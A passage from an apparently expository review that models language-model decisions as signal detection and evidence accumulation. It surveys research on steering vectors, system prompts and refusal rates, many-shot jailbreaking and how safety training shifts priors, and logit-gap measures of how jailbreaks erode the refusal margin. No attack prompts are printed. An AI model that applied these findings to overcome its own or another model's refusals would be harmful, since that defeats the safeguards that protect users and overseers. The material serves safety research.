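But the size of a benefit differs from the strength of the evidence that it exists. A tool that improves the situation by one step is just as clearly helpful as one that improves it by three, so a decider who knew exactly what every tool did should also respond only to whether a tool helps or harms. The questions also conveyed size only weakly, through words such as "slightly" and "dangerously" and through the reader's knowledge of the tool. When another language model rated the tools' strength on a three-point scale, its ratings matched the originals exactly only 67% of the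 time. The result shows that FLIPACT does not measure graded evidence well, but leaves open whether models can weigh graded evidence on other tasks.

Dong and colleagues sampled each answer at a temperature of 0.7, yet nine models run twice gave the same answer both times to between 93% and 100% of the questions. A rate of 46% therefore mostly means that a model consistently says "Yes" to about half of the questions, rather than wavering on each one. In accumulation theory's terms, most of the variation occurs between decisions, where longer deliberation cannot average it out.

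### Moving the criterion by steering and training

Dong and colleagues next tried to move the criterion. They trained a linear classifier to predict a model's own "Yes" and "No" answers from its activations, and used the classifier's weights as a steering vector. They tested the steered models on When2Call, a benchmark in which the model must decide whether a request requires a tool.

In Mistral Small, steering lowered the criterion from +0.39 to −0.13 and raised the share of requests for which the model called a tool from 37% to 55%. The effect was much smaller in most of the other models. Steering moved 11 of the 16 models significantly toward acting, but only four passed all the researchers' checks, which included having an effect at least three times as large as that of random or perpendicular vectors of the same length.

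The steering results are only weak evidence that steering leaves discriminability (d′) unchanged, because Dong and colleagues considered only strengths at which d′ stayed within 25% of its original value.

Their training experiment is more convincing. They used a technique called distillation, training each of four models to reproduce the probabilities of its own steered copy on half of the FLIPACT questions. They then tested the trained models without steering on the other half.

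| Model | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Criterion before | Criterion after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | +2.33 | −2.11 | 60% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | +1.88 | +0.86 | 65% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36 | 0.35 | +2.17 | +0.30 | 59% | 61% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | +3.47 | +0.19 | 59% | 62% |

None of the changes in sensitivity was statistically significant. For Qwen3-8B and Mistral Small, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a change of more than 0.12, which would be large for models whose sensitivity starts at around 0.5.

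Results on five other benchmarks support the same conclusion without relying on a fitted slope. Across all the examples, the researchers calculated how often the model's score for acting was higher on an example where acting was right than on one where it was wrong. This measure of discrimination does not depend on the model's threshold for acting, and it stayed within two percentage points of its original value in every case.

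When Dong and colleagues instead trained the same four models on the correct answers, both sensitivity and the criterion changed. Sensitivity rose by about 0.5 to 1.2, and accuracy rose by 17 to 24 percentage points.

In another comparison, steering closely resembled adding a constant to the log-odds. For each of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the researchers used 50 labelled examples to choose a steering strength. They used the same method to choose a fixed amount to add to the logit of one answer. Adding this amount worked as well as steering in 19 of the 20 cases.

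It is less clear what the constant represents. When the researchers reversed the FLIPACT questions, most of the shift from distillation reversed too, so it was largely a preference for saying "Yes". To see whether anything else had changed, they tested two of the distilled models on two benchmarks without a "Yes" answer. These models moved further toward acting than models trained to copy a simple bias toward "Yes", but in Qwen3-8B the simple bias still produced half to three quarters of the shift. A steering vector can thus combine a willingness to act with a preference for a particular word, and an experiment with only one wording would measure the two together.

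### System prompts and refusal

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found a similar pattern when the nudge was ordinary text. They wrote eight families of system prompts, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking about unclear ones. Each family had three types of prompt (vague, explicit, and explicit with a default action for uncertain cases), and each type had three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts.

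The researchers tested 13 models and gave ten of them 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. They calculated d′ and c from the refusal rates for the two kinds of request. To compare effects, they used partial η², the share of variation that a factor explains after leaving out what the other factors explain.

| Factor | Partial η² for discriminability | Partial η² for criterion |
|---|---|---|
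| Family of system prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of system prompt | 0.014 | 0.188 |
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |

All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that emphasised refusing than under prompts that emphasised answering, but the shift was not large. The average criterion was 0.302 with the refusal prompts and 0.553 with the answering prompts. Assuming a d′ of 2.37, roughly the average across conditions, the signal detection formulas give refusal rates of 81% and 74% for unsafe requests, and 7% and 4% for safe ones.

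Clearer instructions also made models refuse more. The criterion fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.435 with explicit ones and 0.363 when the prompt gave a default action. Discriminability did not differ significantly across the three (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). A developer who adds detailed safety rules may therefore get more refusals, both warranted and unwarranted, without making the model better at telling which requests to refuse.

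The choice of prompt had some effect on discriminability. The average d′ was 2.46 with prompts that emphasised answering and 2.25 with those that emphasised relying on evidence. But most differences between prompt families were not significant, and their direction varied from model to model.

The evidence is thinnest for the most capable models. Because of the cost, Gupta and Tanwisuth gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30 requests each. When they compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, only eight of the requests were unsafe, so a different response to one of those eight under a given prompt would change the hit rate by more than ten percentage points. The main result does not depend on these three models. In the other ten, the family of prompt still had a larger effect on the criterion (partial η² = 0.360) than on discriminability (0.063). But it is uncertain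 whether the strongest models respond to system prompts in the same way.

The researchers' method for identifying refusals adds some uncertainty. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, sorted the replies into six categories without seeing the requests. On 105 replies from the three frontier models, one human rater agreed with the final labels 69% of the time. Most disagreements involved replies that declined part of a request but offered safe help. The signal detection analysis counted both these replies and clarifying questions as non-refusals. If a model stopped refusing an unsafe request and instead asked what the user meant, the analysis would therefore have counted a miss, just as if the model had complied.

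Differences between models were much larger than differences between prompts. A model can also discriminate well but have a poorly placed criterion. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the same request in a new conversation. Llama 3.1 405B discriminated better than GPT-5.2 (d′ of 3.29 compared with 2.40), but it predicted refusal far too often (criterion of −0.86) and was right only 80% of the time, compared with 89% for GPT-5.2. A push of the right size toward predicting compliance could have corrected many of Llama's mistakes without improving its discriminability.

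Steering and system prompts mostly moved the criterion rather than d′, so in accumulation terms they look more like a bias toward one option than a general tendency to decide hastily. The bias could be a head start or a nudge to the drift, because the researchers did not measure how the effect of the same push changed with the amount of deliberation.

### Where the constant shift breaks down

Under greedy decoding, a constant shift toward refusing can never turn a refusal into an answer, but steering sometimes does. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) tested models on questions about images that did not contain enough information for an answer. A steering vector raised the total number of refusals under most conditions, but models also answered some questions they had refused without it. A vector's average effect can therefore obscure opposite effects on individual inputs.

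The later layers of a model may also respond sharply once a push passes a threshold, rather than in proportion to its size. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) mapped how Llama 3 8B responds to changes along its refusal direction. At many tokens, the activations lay in a basin, a region where the model tends to correct small disturbances, and a second, shallower basin lay in the direction of refusal. Later layers might therefore correct a weak push almost completely, while a push strong enough to reach the second basin could have a large, lasting effect.

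Researchers usually add a weak refusal vector at every token of the request and reply, but the basin experiment applied a stronger push only at the first token of the reply. If the activations then stay in the refusal basin, a single early push could have the same effect as many later ones. Among the accumulation models, this would most resemble a leaky competing accumulator in which inhibition exceeds the leak, so that an early lead reinforces itself.

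Steering also changes properties that the researcher didn't intend to change, by the same arithmetic as the intended effect. If the model reads another property from its activations with weights $u$, adding $\alpha v$ changes that property by $\alpha\,(u\cdot v)$, which is zero only if $v$ is perpendicular to $u$. In *Stories in Space*, Llama 3.1 8B rated the emotional tone of short stories after each sentence. Steering toward sadness raised its ratings of anger and lowered its ratings of happiness.

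These side effects were partly predictable. The researchers mapped emotions using the model's unsteered ratings, placing emotions with similar ratings close together. The closer two emotions were on the map, the more steering toward one tended to raise the other, with a correlation of 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for genres. Vectors made from a difference of averages had smaller side effects than those made from a linear classifier, but also a smaller maximum effect on the target emotion.

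At large strengths, even the intended effect breaks down. Only one of the strengths that Dong and colleagues tried on Gemma 3 12B in FLIPACT met their conditions for a stable result. At that strength, the model answered "Yes" to 47% of the questions. Doubling the strength raised this to 81% and pushed the fitted criterion off the scale. The researchers also tested eight random vectors, two for each of four models, increasing their strength to try to disturb the answers as much as the real steering vector did. Four of these vectors made the model give the same answer to every question.

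Longer replies can also become incoherent. When Wang and colleagues removed three or five directions from Qwen2.5-3B instead of one, its text began to get worse, so they counted steering as successful only if the reply was coherent and showed the intended behaviour.

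## Many examples in the prompt, and how they add to steering

Examples in a prompt are nudges that can be counted, so they test accumulation more directly than a steering vector or a system prompt does. If each example adds to a running total, the log-odds should rise with the number of examples, and applying a steering vector at the same time should have the same effect as adding a certain number of examples.

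### What grew with the number of examples

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) measured how models respond to many-shot prompts, which contain dozens or hundreds of example exchanges showing one behaviour, in this case one that safety training discourages. The models, which included Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now several generations old. On several kinds of harmful request, 5 examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 consistently made it comply. On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models tested give the answers shown in the examples.

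The researchers also recorded $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability of the harmful answer. When $P$ is small, this is almost the log-odds with its sign reversed. At a probability of 1%, for example, $-\ln P$ is 4.61 and the log-odds are −4.60. On average, it followed a power law in the number of examples, $n$:

$$-\ln P = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

If $K$ is zero, this is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. $C$ sets the line's intercept and $\alpha$ sets its slope. With $C=5$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the probability is 0.7% after one example, 29% after 16 and 73% after 256.

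Results on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, also followed power laws. The response to harmful examples therefore seems to come from a model's general ability to learn from its prompt. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster, with a higher $\alpha$.

Safety training raised $C$ but did not reduce $\alpha$ or raise $K$, whether it used ordinary supervised training, reinforcement learning, or supervised training on many-shot prompts with up to ten examples. With $\alpha=0.5$, doubling $C$ quadruples the number of examples needed to reach any given probability, which may be enough protection if the model can read only short prompts. To protect a model at every prompt length, training would have to bring $\alpha$ close to zero or raise $K$.

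For long answers, $P$ is the probability of one particular text, so $C$ partly measures how predictable the wording is. The yes-or-no questions avoid this problem.

A change to the prompt could have a large effect even when the examples stayed in place. With 205 examples, prompts about deception succeeded 61% of the time. Adding examples of refusals reduced this to 54%, while adding written warnings reduced it to 2%. The refusals lowered the log-odds of success by about 0.3, and the warnings lowered them by about 4.3.

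### Safety training as a lower prior

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a different curve from Bayes' theorem. In the simplest version, a prompt could come from either of two sources, one that shows the unwanted behaviour and one that doesn't. Before any examples, the two have probabilities $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$. Each example has probability $P^+$ under the first source and $P^-$ under the second. After $n$ examples, the log-odds in favour of the first source are

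$$L_n = \ln\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-} + \eta\, n \ln\frac{P^+}{P^-}$$

where $\eta$ is a fitted number that allows examples to be more or less informative. This is the same calculation as for the bags of red and blue balls. The prior odds give one answer a head start, and each example then adds a fixed amount.

Suppose the prior probability of the first source is 1%, $P^+$ is 0.9, $P^-$ is 0.3 and $\eta$ is 1. The log-odds start at −4.6 and rise by ln 3, about 1.1, with each example, so the first source becomes more likely than the second after five examples. The predicted chance of the behaviour is the average of 0.9 and 0.3, weighted by the probabilities of the two sources. It levels off at 90% while the log-odds keep rising, so a plateau in behaviour does not show that accumulation has stopped.

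If safety training lowers the prior probability of the behaviour to 0.01%, the log-odds start at −9.2 and the ninth example pushes them above zero. Overcoming a prior a hundred times lower takes only about four more examples.

Arora and colleagues found this pattern when they compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the fitted prior for unsafe behaviours, but enough examples still overcame it. In accumulation terms, this result and Anil's suggest that safety training moves the starting point further from the harmful answer but mostly leaves the drift unchanged.

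Experiments on small models trained on artificial data suggest that this depends on the training method. Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning mostly changed the prior. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, also changed the probabilities of individual examples, and all the curves fitted worse afterwards.

Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian curve described the data about as well as three alternatives, including the power law. Its average error was 0.163, and theirs ranged from 0.160 to 0.168. In the small artificial models, the Bayesian curve extrapolated better. When the researchers fitted each curve to the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest, its error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law. Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with Bayesian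 learning, but do not claim to have proved that language models work this way.

### Adding steering to the formula

Bigelow and colleagues extended the Bayesian account to steering in a paper first released in November 2025 and revised in March 2026. Their belief-dynamics model concerns a target concept $c$, such as a psychopathic persona, and its complement $c'$, which covers everything else. Given a prompt $x$, Bayes' theorem gives the log-odds of the target as

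$$L = \ln\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \ln\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

The first term is the prior, and the second is the evidence in the prompt.

Every example in these prompts fits the target persona and contradicts its complement. If each counted equally, $N$ examples would contribute an amount proportional to $N$, as in Arora's formula. Bigelow and colleagues instead used the power law to discount later examples. If the $n$th example contributes $An^{-\alpha}$, the total is approximately

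$$\int_0^N A n^{-\alpha}\,dn = \frac{A}{1-\alpha}N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

With $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the total is $\sqrt N$. The first example then adds 1 to the log-odds, the tenth adds 0.16 and the hundredth adds 0.05.

This step is partly heuristic. The power law describes how $-\ln P$ falls, but when the logistic function converts the total into a probability, $-\ln P$ eventually falls faster than any power law. The exponent is therefore best treated as a fitted description of diminishing returns.

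Steering enters through the prior, because a vector of strength $m$ adds roughly the same amount, $am$, to the log-odds for every prompt. An example's contribution, by contrast, depends on what it shows. Writing $b$ for the original prior log-odds gives the complete model:

$$L = am + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}$$

(The paper's equations are inconsistent about the sign of $L$ in the logistic curve. With the sign used here, more examples make the persona more likely.)

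The algebra would be the same if steering added a fixed amount of evidence instead of changing the prior. But the formula rules out steering making each example count for more. In accumulation terms, steering moves the starting point toward the persona without changing the drift rate.

### Trading examples for steering

The model tips toward the persona when $L$ reaches zero, which happens at

$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{am+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

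With the illustrative values $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $a=2$, the formula becomes $N^*=(6-2m)^2$. The model then tips at 36 examples without steering, 16 at a steering strength of 1 and 4 at a strength of 2. The table gives the chance that an answer matches the persona.

| Examples | $m=-1$ | $m=0$ | $m=1$ | $m=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.25% | 1.8% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 1.8% | 12% | 50% |
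| 16 | 1.8% | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 64 | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.75% |

Each unit of steering adds 2 to the log-odds, but the number of examples it replaces varies because later examples add less than earlier ones. The first unit replaces the last 20 examples needed to reach the tipping point, and the second replaces the 12 before those. Steering against the persona at a strength of 1 raises the tipping point from 36 to 64 examples.

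The steep middle of the logistic curve in Bigelow and colleagues' formula is enough to produce the change near the tipping point, which they describe as a sudden shift between phases.

If steering were a drift nudge, it would multiply the value of every example, as in $L=-6+(1+0.5m)\sqrt N$. The model would still tip at 36 examples without steering and at 16 with a steering strength of 1, but at a strength of 2 it would tip at 9 rather than 4. Steering would also have no effect when there are no examples.

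### How well the formula predicts

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about what the model would say. The sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. In each set, the answer that matched the persona was "Yes" for half of the questions and "No" for the other half. A steering vector that only made "Yes" more likely would therefore not have raised the average rate of matching answers.

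The researchers used up to 128 examples and averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random sequences for each combination of example count and steering strength. They fitted the four numbers $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to the resulting 725 averages for each model and dataset. They then left out a few neighbouring strengths at a time and predicted the missing results from the rest.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the actual probabilities. Predicted and actual tipping points had a correlation of 0.97. Two other models gave similar results:

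| Model | Correlation for probabilities | Correlation for tipping points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The correlation for probabilities was also 0.98 in the larger Llama 3.1 70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples. It was 0.87 for traits that models claim more readily, such as an interest in science, and 0.96 on a task in which the examples swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences.

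These correlations are impressive for a formula with four fitted numbers, but they make it look more precisely tested than it is. Many of the averages were close to 100%, so any curve that rises in roughly the right place will correlate strongly with them. The steering strengths left out of the fitting also mostly lay between those used in it. Predicting the effect of 128 examples from the first ten would be a harder test. Another would be to add a term that lets steering change the value of each example and see whether the predictions improve.

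A good fit to the average also can't show that evidence built up gradually within any one prompt. If the model switched abruptly to the persona in each sequence, but after a different number of examples each time, the average would still rise smoothly.

The formula also covers only a choice between a concept and its complement, and the researchers used only one method for making steering vectors. Steering had no clear effect in phi-4-mini, and it worked at only one or a few layers in the other models. At large steering strengths, the rate of persona-matching answers fell back to 50%, even with many examples. Because "Yes" matched the persona in exactly half of the questions, a model that gave the same answer to every question would also score 50%. Here too, strong steering may have made the models unable to tell inputs apart.

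### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

In the belief-dynamics formula, each further example adds less, but their total effect keeps growing. With $\alpha=0.5$, going from 5 examples to 50 more than triples their contribution to the log-odds. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) found no such growth when the examples were a model's earlier verdicts in the same conversation.

Temkit asked 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, to judge 63 pieces of code, online comments and meals. Each item appeared either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 questions and answers about other items. These earlier answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. Adding these earlier exchanges changed the model's most common answer in 15.3% of the comparisons. The average shift was about five percentage points, and it was the same after 5 turns as after 50. As the logistic curve predicts, the shift was larger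 for items that had received mixed answers when shown alone. It averaged 13.5 points for the most uncertain items and 4.1 for those the model had answered the same way every time.

Temkit concludes that models follow the majority answer in their history and that gradual Bayesian updating does not fit the data. But the direction of the shift is doubtful. The paper's formula gives a positive score to a move toward the majority answer, yet the average score for mostly-"no" histories was −0.113. Temkit also measured the probability that the first token would be "Yes" in two small models, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B. Mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" histories both made "Yes" more likely than it was with no history.

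Evenly split histories had an average score of −0.101, almost the same as mostly-"no" ones, so much of the measured effect may come from having a history of verdicts, whatever the verdicts were. There is no reason to expect such an effect to grow with the number of "no" answers.

Comparing the two kinds of history removes any effect they share. Between 5 and 50 turns, the probability of "Yes" in Llama rose by 13 percentage points after mostly-"yes" histories and by 4 after mostly-"no" ones. The gap therefore widened by 9 points, as expected if evidence accumulates. In GPT-4.1 Nano, neither probability changed clearly.

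Temkit's histories also contained little evidence for a general preference. The earlier verdicts were correct, so the quality of the code or the meal explained each one. A careful reader could not infer from ten rejections of bad code whether the eleventh piece was bad. The persona examples, by contrast, repeatedly contradicted the model's normal answers, and only a different persona explained them.

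*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) compared agents' actions in identical situations and found that they imitated their own earlier responses more strongly when the context was longer.

### Compliance that comes and goes

Over many turns, a model can also go back to refusing after it has complied. In *Profiling the Irrational Agent*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 13 models choose between complying and refusing in each of 50 turns, with feedback after each choice. The models' average vulnerability score was 0.00 in the neutral scenario and 0.76 in the most effective of the eight scenarios tested.

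The researchers described each sequence with a learning model that assigns a value $Q$ to each option. In log-odds, the choice is

$$L_t = \beta\left[Q_t(\text{comply}) - Q_t(\text{refuse}) + \theta \pm \lambda\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is a fixed preference for complying, and $\beta$ determines how consistently the choice follows the values. The inertia $\lambda$ is added if the model complied in the previous turn and subtracted if it refused. It works like a head start for the last choice, whereas in people the tendency to repeat a choice came mainly from the drift.

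After each turn, the value of the chosen option moves part of the way toward the reward $r$:

$$Q_{t+1} = (1-\epsilon)Q_t + \epsilon r$$

This is a leaky accumulator, because the old value shrinks at each update. The average fitted $\epsilon$ was 0.74 when the reward was better than expected and 0.18 when it was worse. So a better-than-expected reward replaced about three quarters of the old value, while a worse-than-expected one replaced less than a fifth.

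Cumulative compliance rose over the 50 turns, but in windows of five turns, Yang and colleagues saw spikes followed by recovery. DeepSeek-R1, which had high inertia, began complying within five turns and tended to continue, whereas a Gemini model complied and then recovered. A formula in which the log-odds only rise with $N$ can't produce a recovery. However, the persona prompts contained only matching examples, while the feedback in this task could favour either choice, so a perfect accumulator might also have reversed.

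The evidence for the individual parts of the learning model is limited. The version with every part fit best, but the comparison did not penalize extra parameters, and a fuller version can always fit at least as well. The language models also had to choose between two options and could not ask a question or offer partial help.

### Whether old evidence leaks away

Diminishing returns and a leak both make the total grow more slowly, but only a leak sets an upper limit on the total. The table shows the total when each example initially adds 1.

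| Type of accumulation | Total after 5 examples | Total after 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 5 | 50 | None |
| Diminishing returns ($\sqrt N$) | 2.2 | 7.1 | None |
| Keeps 90% of the total at each step | 4.1 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Keeps 50% of the total at each step | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

Temkit's results seem to rule out a leak, although a leak that keeps half of the total would explain why they did not change between 5 and 50 turns. With such a leak, only the last few turns would matter. Temkit tested this by placing five mostly-"no" turns at the start, at the end or at intervals in a 50-turn conversation that was otherwise evenly split. The average scores were nearly identical, at −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38.

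However, evenly split histories of 50 turns had already produced scores of −0.30 and −0.45 in the same two models on the same kind of item. Those scores also average −0.38. The five turns may have had no effect wherever they were placed, in which case the experiment can't show whether their position mattered.

More direct evidence for a leak comes from sequences of random events. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed models 100 coin flips, with a 75% chance of heads for the first 50 and 25% for the rest. A Bayesian calculation that gave old flips gradually less weight matched the models' predictions better than one that weighted all flips equally. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, found the same with dice and with numbers drawn from a bell curve. The instruction-tuned versions of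 their three small models discounted old evidence faster than the original versions.

The probabilities changed halfway through all of these sequences, so forgetting was useful. A model that recognised the change and disregarded the earlier results would look leaky even if it had perfect access to them. These experiments therefore don't show that models lose old evidence when it is still relevant.

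A leak fits the results less well on tasks where the underlying probability stays fixed. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on coins whose bias never changed. Smaller models' predictions were often too close to 50%, while larger models' were often too close to 0% or 100%. A leak would make predictions follow recent flips more closely, but would not by itself make them consistently more extreme than the coin's bias. The smaller models' predictions also depended on whether the flips arrived in one prompt or one per turn, so the number of heads and tails did not fully determine the log-odds.

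*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examined belief updates inside Llama 3.1 70B during repeated games. Early updates were about the right size, but later ones were too small. A leaky accumulator's later updates should be too large, because it has lost part of its old evidence and each new observation therefore changes its beliefs more than it would with perfect memory. The small later updates look more like the diminishing returns in the belief-dynamics formula.

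Whether the examples' total contribution has a ceiling matters for safety training. If training lowers a model's starting log-odds to −12 and the examples contribute $\sqrt N$, the model still tips at 144 examples. If instead each example adds 1 and the accumulator keeps 90% of its total at each step, the examples can never contribute more than 10, and the model never tips. The protection itself would not leak away, because training builds it into the model's weights. Anil and colleagues saw no plateau in Claude 2.0's rate of harmful responses with prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens, so if there was a ceiling, it was too high to protect that model.

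## Jailbreaks and the refusal margin

A many-shot prompt uses hundreds of examples to push a model toward complying, but most jailbreaks are much shorter. How far a jailbreak must push the model depends on how strongly the model initially favours refusing. Researchers measure this preference as the refusal margin at the first token of the reply.

### The margin at the first token

Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, listed tokens that typically open refusals and tokens that typically open compliant replies. Their margin is the highest logit on the first list minus the highest on the second:

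$$\Delta = \max_{i\,\in\,\text{refuse}} u_i \;-\; \max_{j\,\in\,\text{comply}} u_j$$

They measured it for 520 harmful requests in three small open models, before and after instruction and safety training.

| Model | Median margin before training | Median margin after | Average increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −3.8 | +1.5 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +0.8 | +12.7 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +2.4 | +14.8 | 11.6 |

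In every model, training widened the margin for at least 97.5% of the requests. Llama's median margin is 12.7, which makes the leading refusal token about 330,000 times as probable as the leading compliant one. A nudge of 2 would still leave it about 44,000 times as probable. In Qwen, the same nudge would put the compliant token ahead for more than half of the requests. The comparison between models is rough because the margin depends on the token lists and on how each model splits words into tokens.

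Under greedy decoding, 92% to 99% of the trained models' replies began with a token on the refusal list. Even Qwen's small margin was enough for this. Most of the other replies opened with a longer preamble, which a first-token measurement misses.

### Contributions that depend on one another

When someone adds text to a request, each new token changes the margin. Li and Liu treat a jailbreak as successful at the first token where the reductions add up to at least the original margin. By arithmetic, this condition is met whenever the margin falls to zero or below. If the margin goes from 6 to 5, then to 1, then to −1, the reductions of 1, 4 and 2 add up to 7, which is more than the original 6. The sum can predict a jailbreak only if a token has about the same effect wherever it appears.

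Tokens' effects on the refusal margin add up only approximately. Li and Liu estimated each token's effect as if the token came directly after the request, then compared the estimate with its actual effect within a longer text. The correlation was 0.60 in Gemma, 0.42 in Llama and 0.11 in Qwen. Shortcuts in the estimate may explain some of the mismatch. But they also note that a phrase can reduce the margin by more than its tokens would separately, and that each token's contribution depends on what came before it, so order matters.

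Texts that closed more of the margin also tended to succeed more often. Li and Liu call this an internal consistency check, because they had selected the texts for closing the margin. They report the same pattern for texts they had not selected this way, which is better evidence that the margin matters.

### Following the margin through a reply

A model can start to comply and then refuse, so Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, measured the margin at every token of the reply, a method they call Temporal Logit Observability. They tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with three kinds of jailbreak: a conversation over several turns, a computer-optimised string of text, and a fictional scenario. They ran 60 harmful requests for each combination of model and jailbreak, or 720 attempts in total, all with greedy decoding.

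Their score, $S_t$, is the average of the ten highest logits on a list of compliance tokens minus the same average for refusal tokens. It is a refusal margin with the sign reversed, so positive values favour complying. The researchers recorded the score before the reply began, $S_0$, and its average over the reply, $\bar S$. To compare models whose scores have different scales, they converted each average to a relative position:

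$$\text{position} = \frac{M_{\text{successful}} - M_{\text{harmful}}}{M_{\text{harmless}} - M_{\text{harmful}}}$$

Here $M$ is the average of either $S_0$ or $\bar S$ over a group of attempts. The harmful group contains all the harmful requests, and the harmless group contains harmless requests in the same jailbreak format. A position of 0 means that successful jailbreaks had the same average as the harmful group, and 1 means that they had the same average as the harmless group. For Llama with the fictional scenario, the average $S_0$ was 4.43 for harmful requests and 6.50 for harmless ones. Successful jailbreaks averaged about 5.2, roughly a third of the way from the harmful average to the harmless one. Measured by $\bar S$, which covers the whole reply, they were 84% of the way.

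| Model | Jailbreak | Success rate | Position before reply | Position during reply | Larger shift | Success rate with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Conversation | 5.0% | 0.79 | 0.66 | Before | 5.0% |
| | Optimised string | 8.3% | 1.01 | 3.80 | During | 1.7% |
| | Fictional scenario | 55.0% | 0.35 | 0.84 | During | 8.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Conversation | 5.0% | 0.49 | 0.79 | Unclear | 5.0% |
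| | Optimised string | 56.7% | 0.30 | −0.17 | Before | 53.3% |
| | Fictional scenario | 80.0% | −0.18 | 0.00 | Unclear | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Conversation | 40.0% | 0.32 | 0.07 | Unclear | 40.0% |
| | Optimised string | 76.7% | 0.01 | 0.00 | Unclear | 8.3% |
| | Fictional scenario | 58.3% | 0.14 | 0.31 | Unclear | 5.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Conversation | 18.3% | 0.09 | 0.22 | During | 18.3% |
| | Optimised string | 33.3% | 0.27 | 0.79 | During | 11.7% |
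| | Fictional scenario | 38.3% | 0.72 | 0.55 | Before | 0.0% |

Park and colleagues call a larger shift before the reply "pre-generation bias" and a larger shift during it "in-generation bias". "Unclear" means that the successful attempts did not differ reliably from the rest on these measures. The same jailbreak could produce different patterns in different models. For example, the fictional scenario succeeded about equally often in Llama and Qwen, but the shift during the reply was much larger in Llama.

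Some of the differences come from the formula. The harmful group includes the successful attempts, so the numerator equals the difference between successful and failed attempts multiplied by the failure rate. When 80% of attempts succeed, only a fifth of that difference remains. So a position near zero at a high success rate doesn't show that the jailbreak had no effect before or during the reply. Llama's position of 3.80 comes from only five successful attempts.

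### Whether the two biases are a starting point and a drift

In accumulation terms, pre-generation bias might act as a head start and in-generation bias as a change in drift. If the jailbreak changes the drift, successful and failed attempts should become easier to tell apart as the reply continues. Park and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful attempt has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

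| Score used | AUC, all attempts together | AUC, average of the 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reply | 0.680 | 0.705 |
| First three tokens | 0.723 | 0.705 |
| First five tokens | 0.771 | 0.717 |
| Whole reply | 0.758 | 0.750 |

The first five tokens seem to add a lot of information when all the attempts are pooled, but almost none on average within a single combination of model and jailbreak. Much of the apparent gain must therefore come from differences between models and jailbreaks. Exceptions include the optimised string in Mistral, where the AUC rose from 0.745 before the reply to 0.827 over the first five tokens.

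The two measurements also overlap, because a model chooses its first token using its logits at the end of the prompt. $S_0$ and $S_1$ should therefore be the same apart from rounding, and their average AUCs across the four models are almost identical, at 0.698 and 0.699.

The later scores also depend on how the reply began, because opening with an apology makes further refusal more likely. A head start at the first token could therefore produce a growing difference later, as in an accumulator whose early lead reinforces itself. On average, these results look more like a head start than a steady drift, but they are too noisy to be conclusive. In Qwen, the word lists barely distinguished success from failure, and two of the other combinations had only three successes each.

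### What a change of sign means

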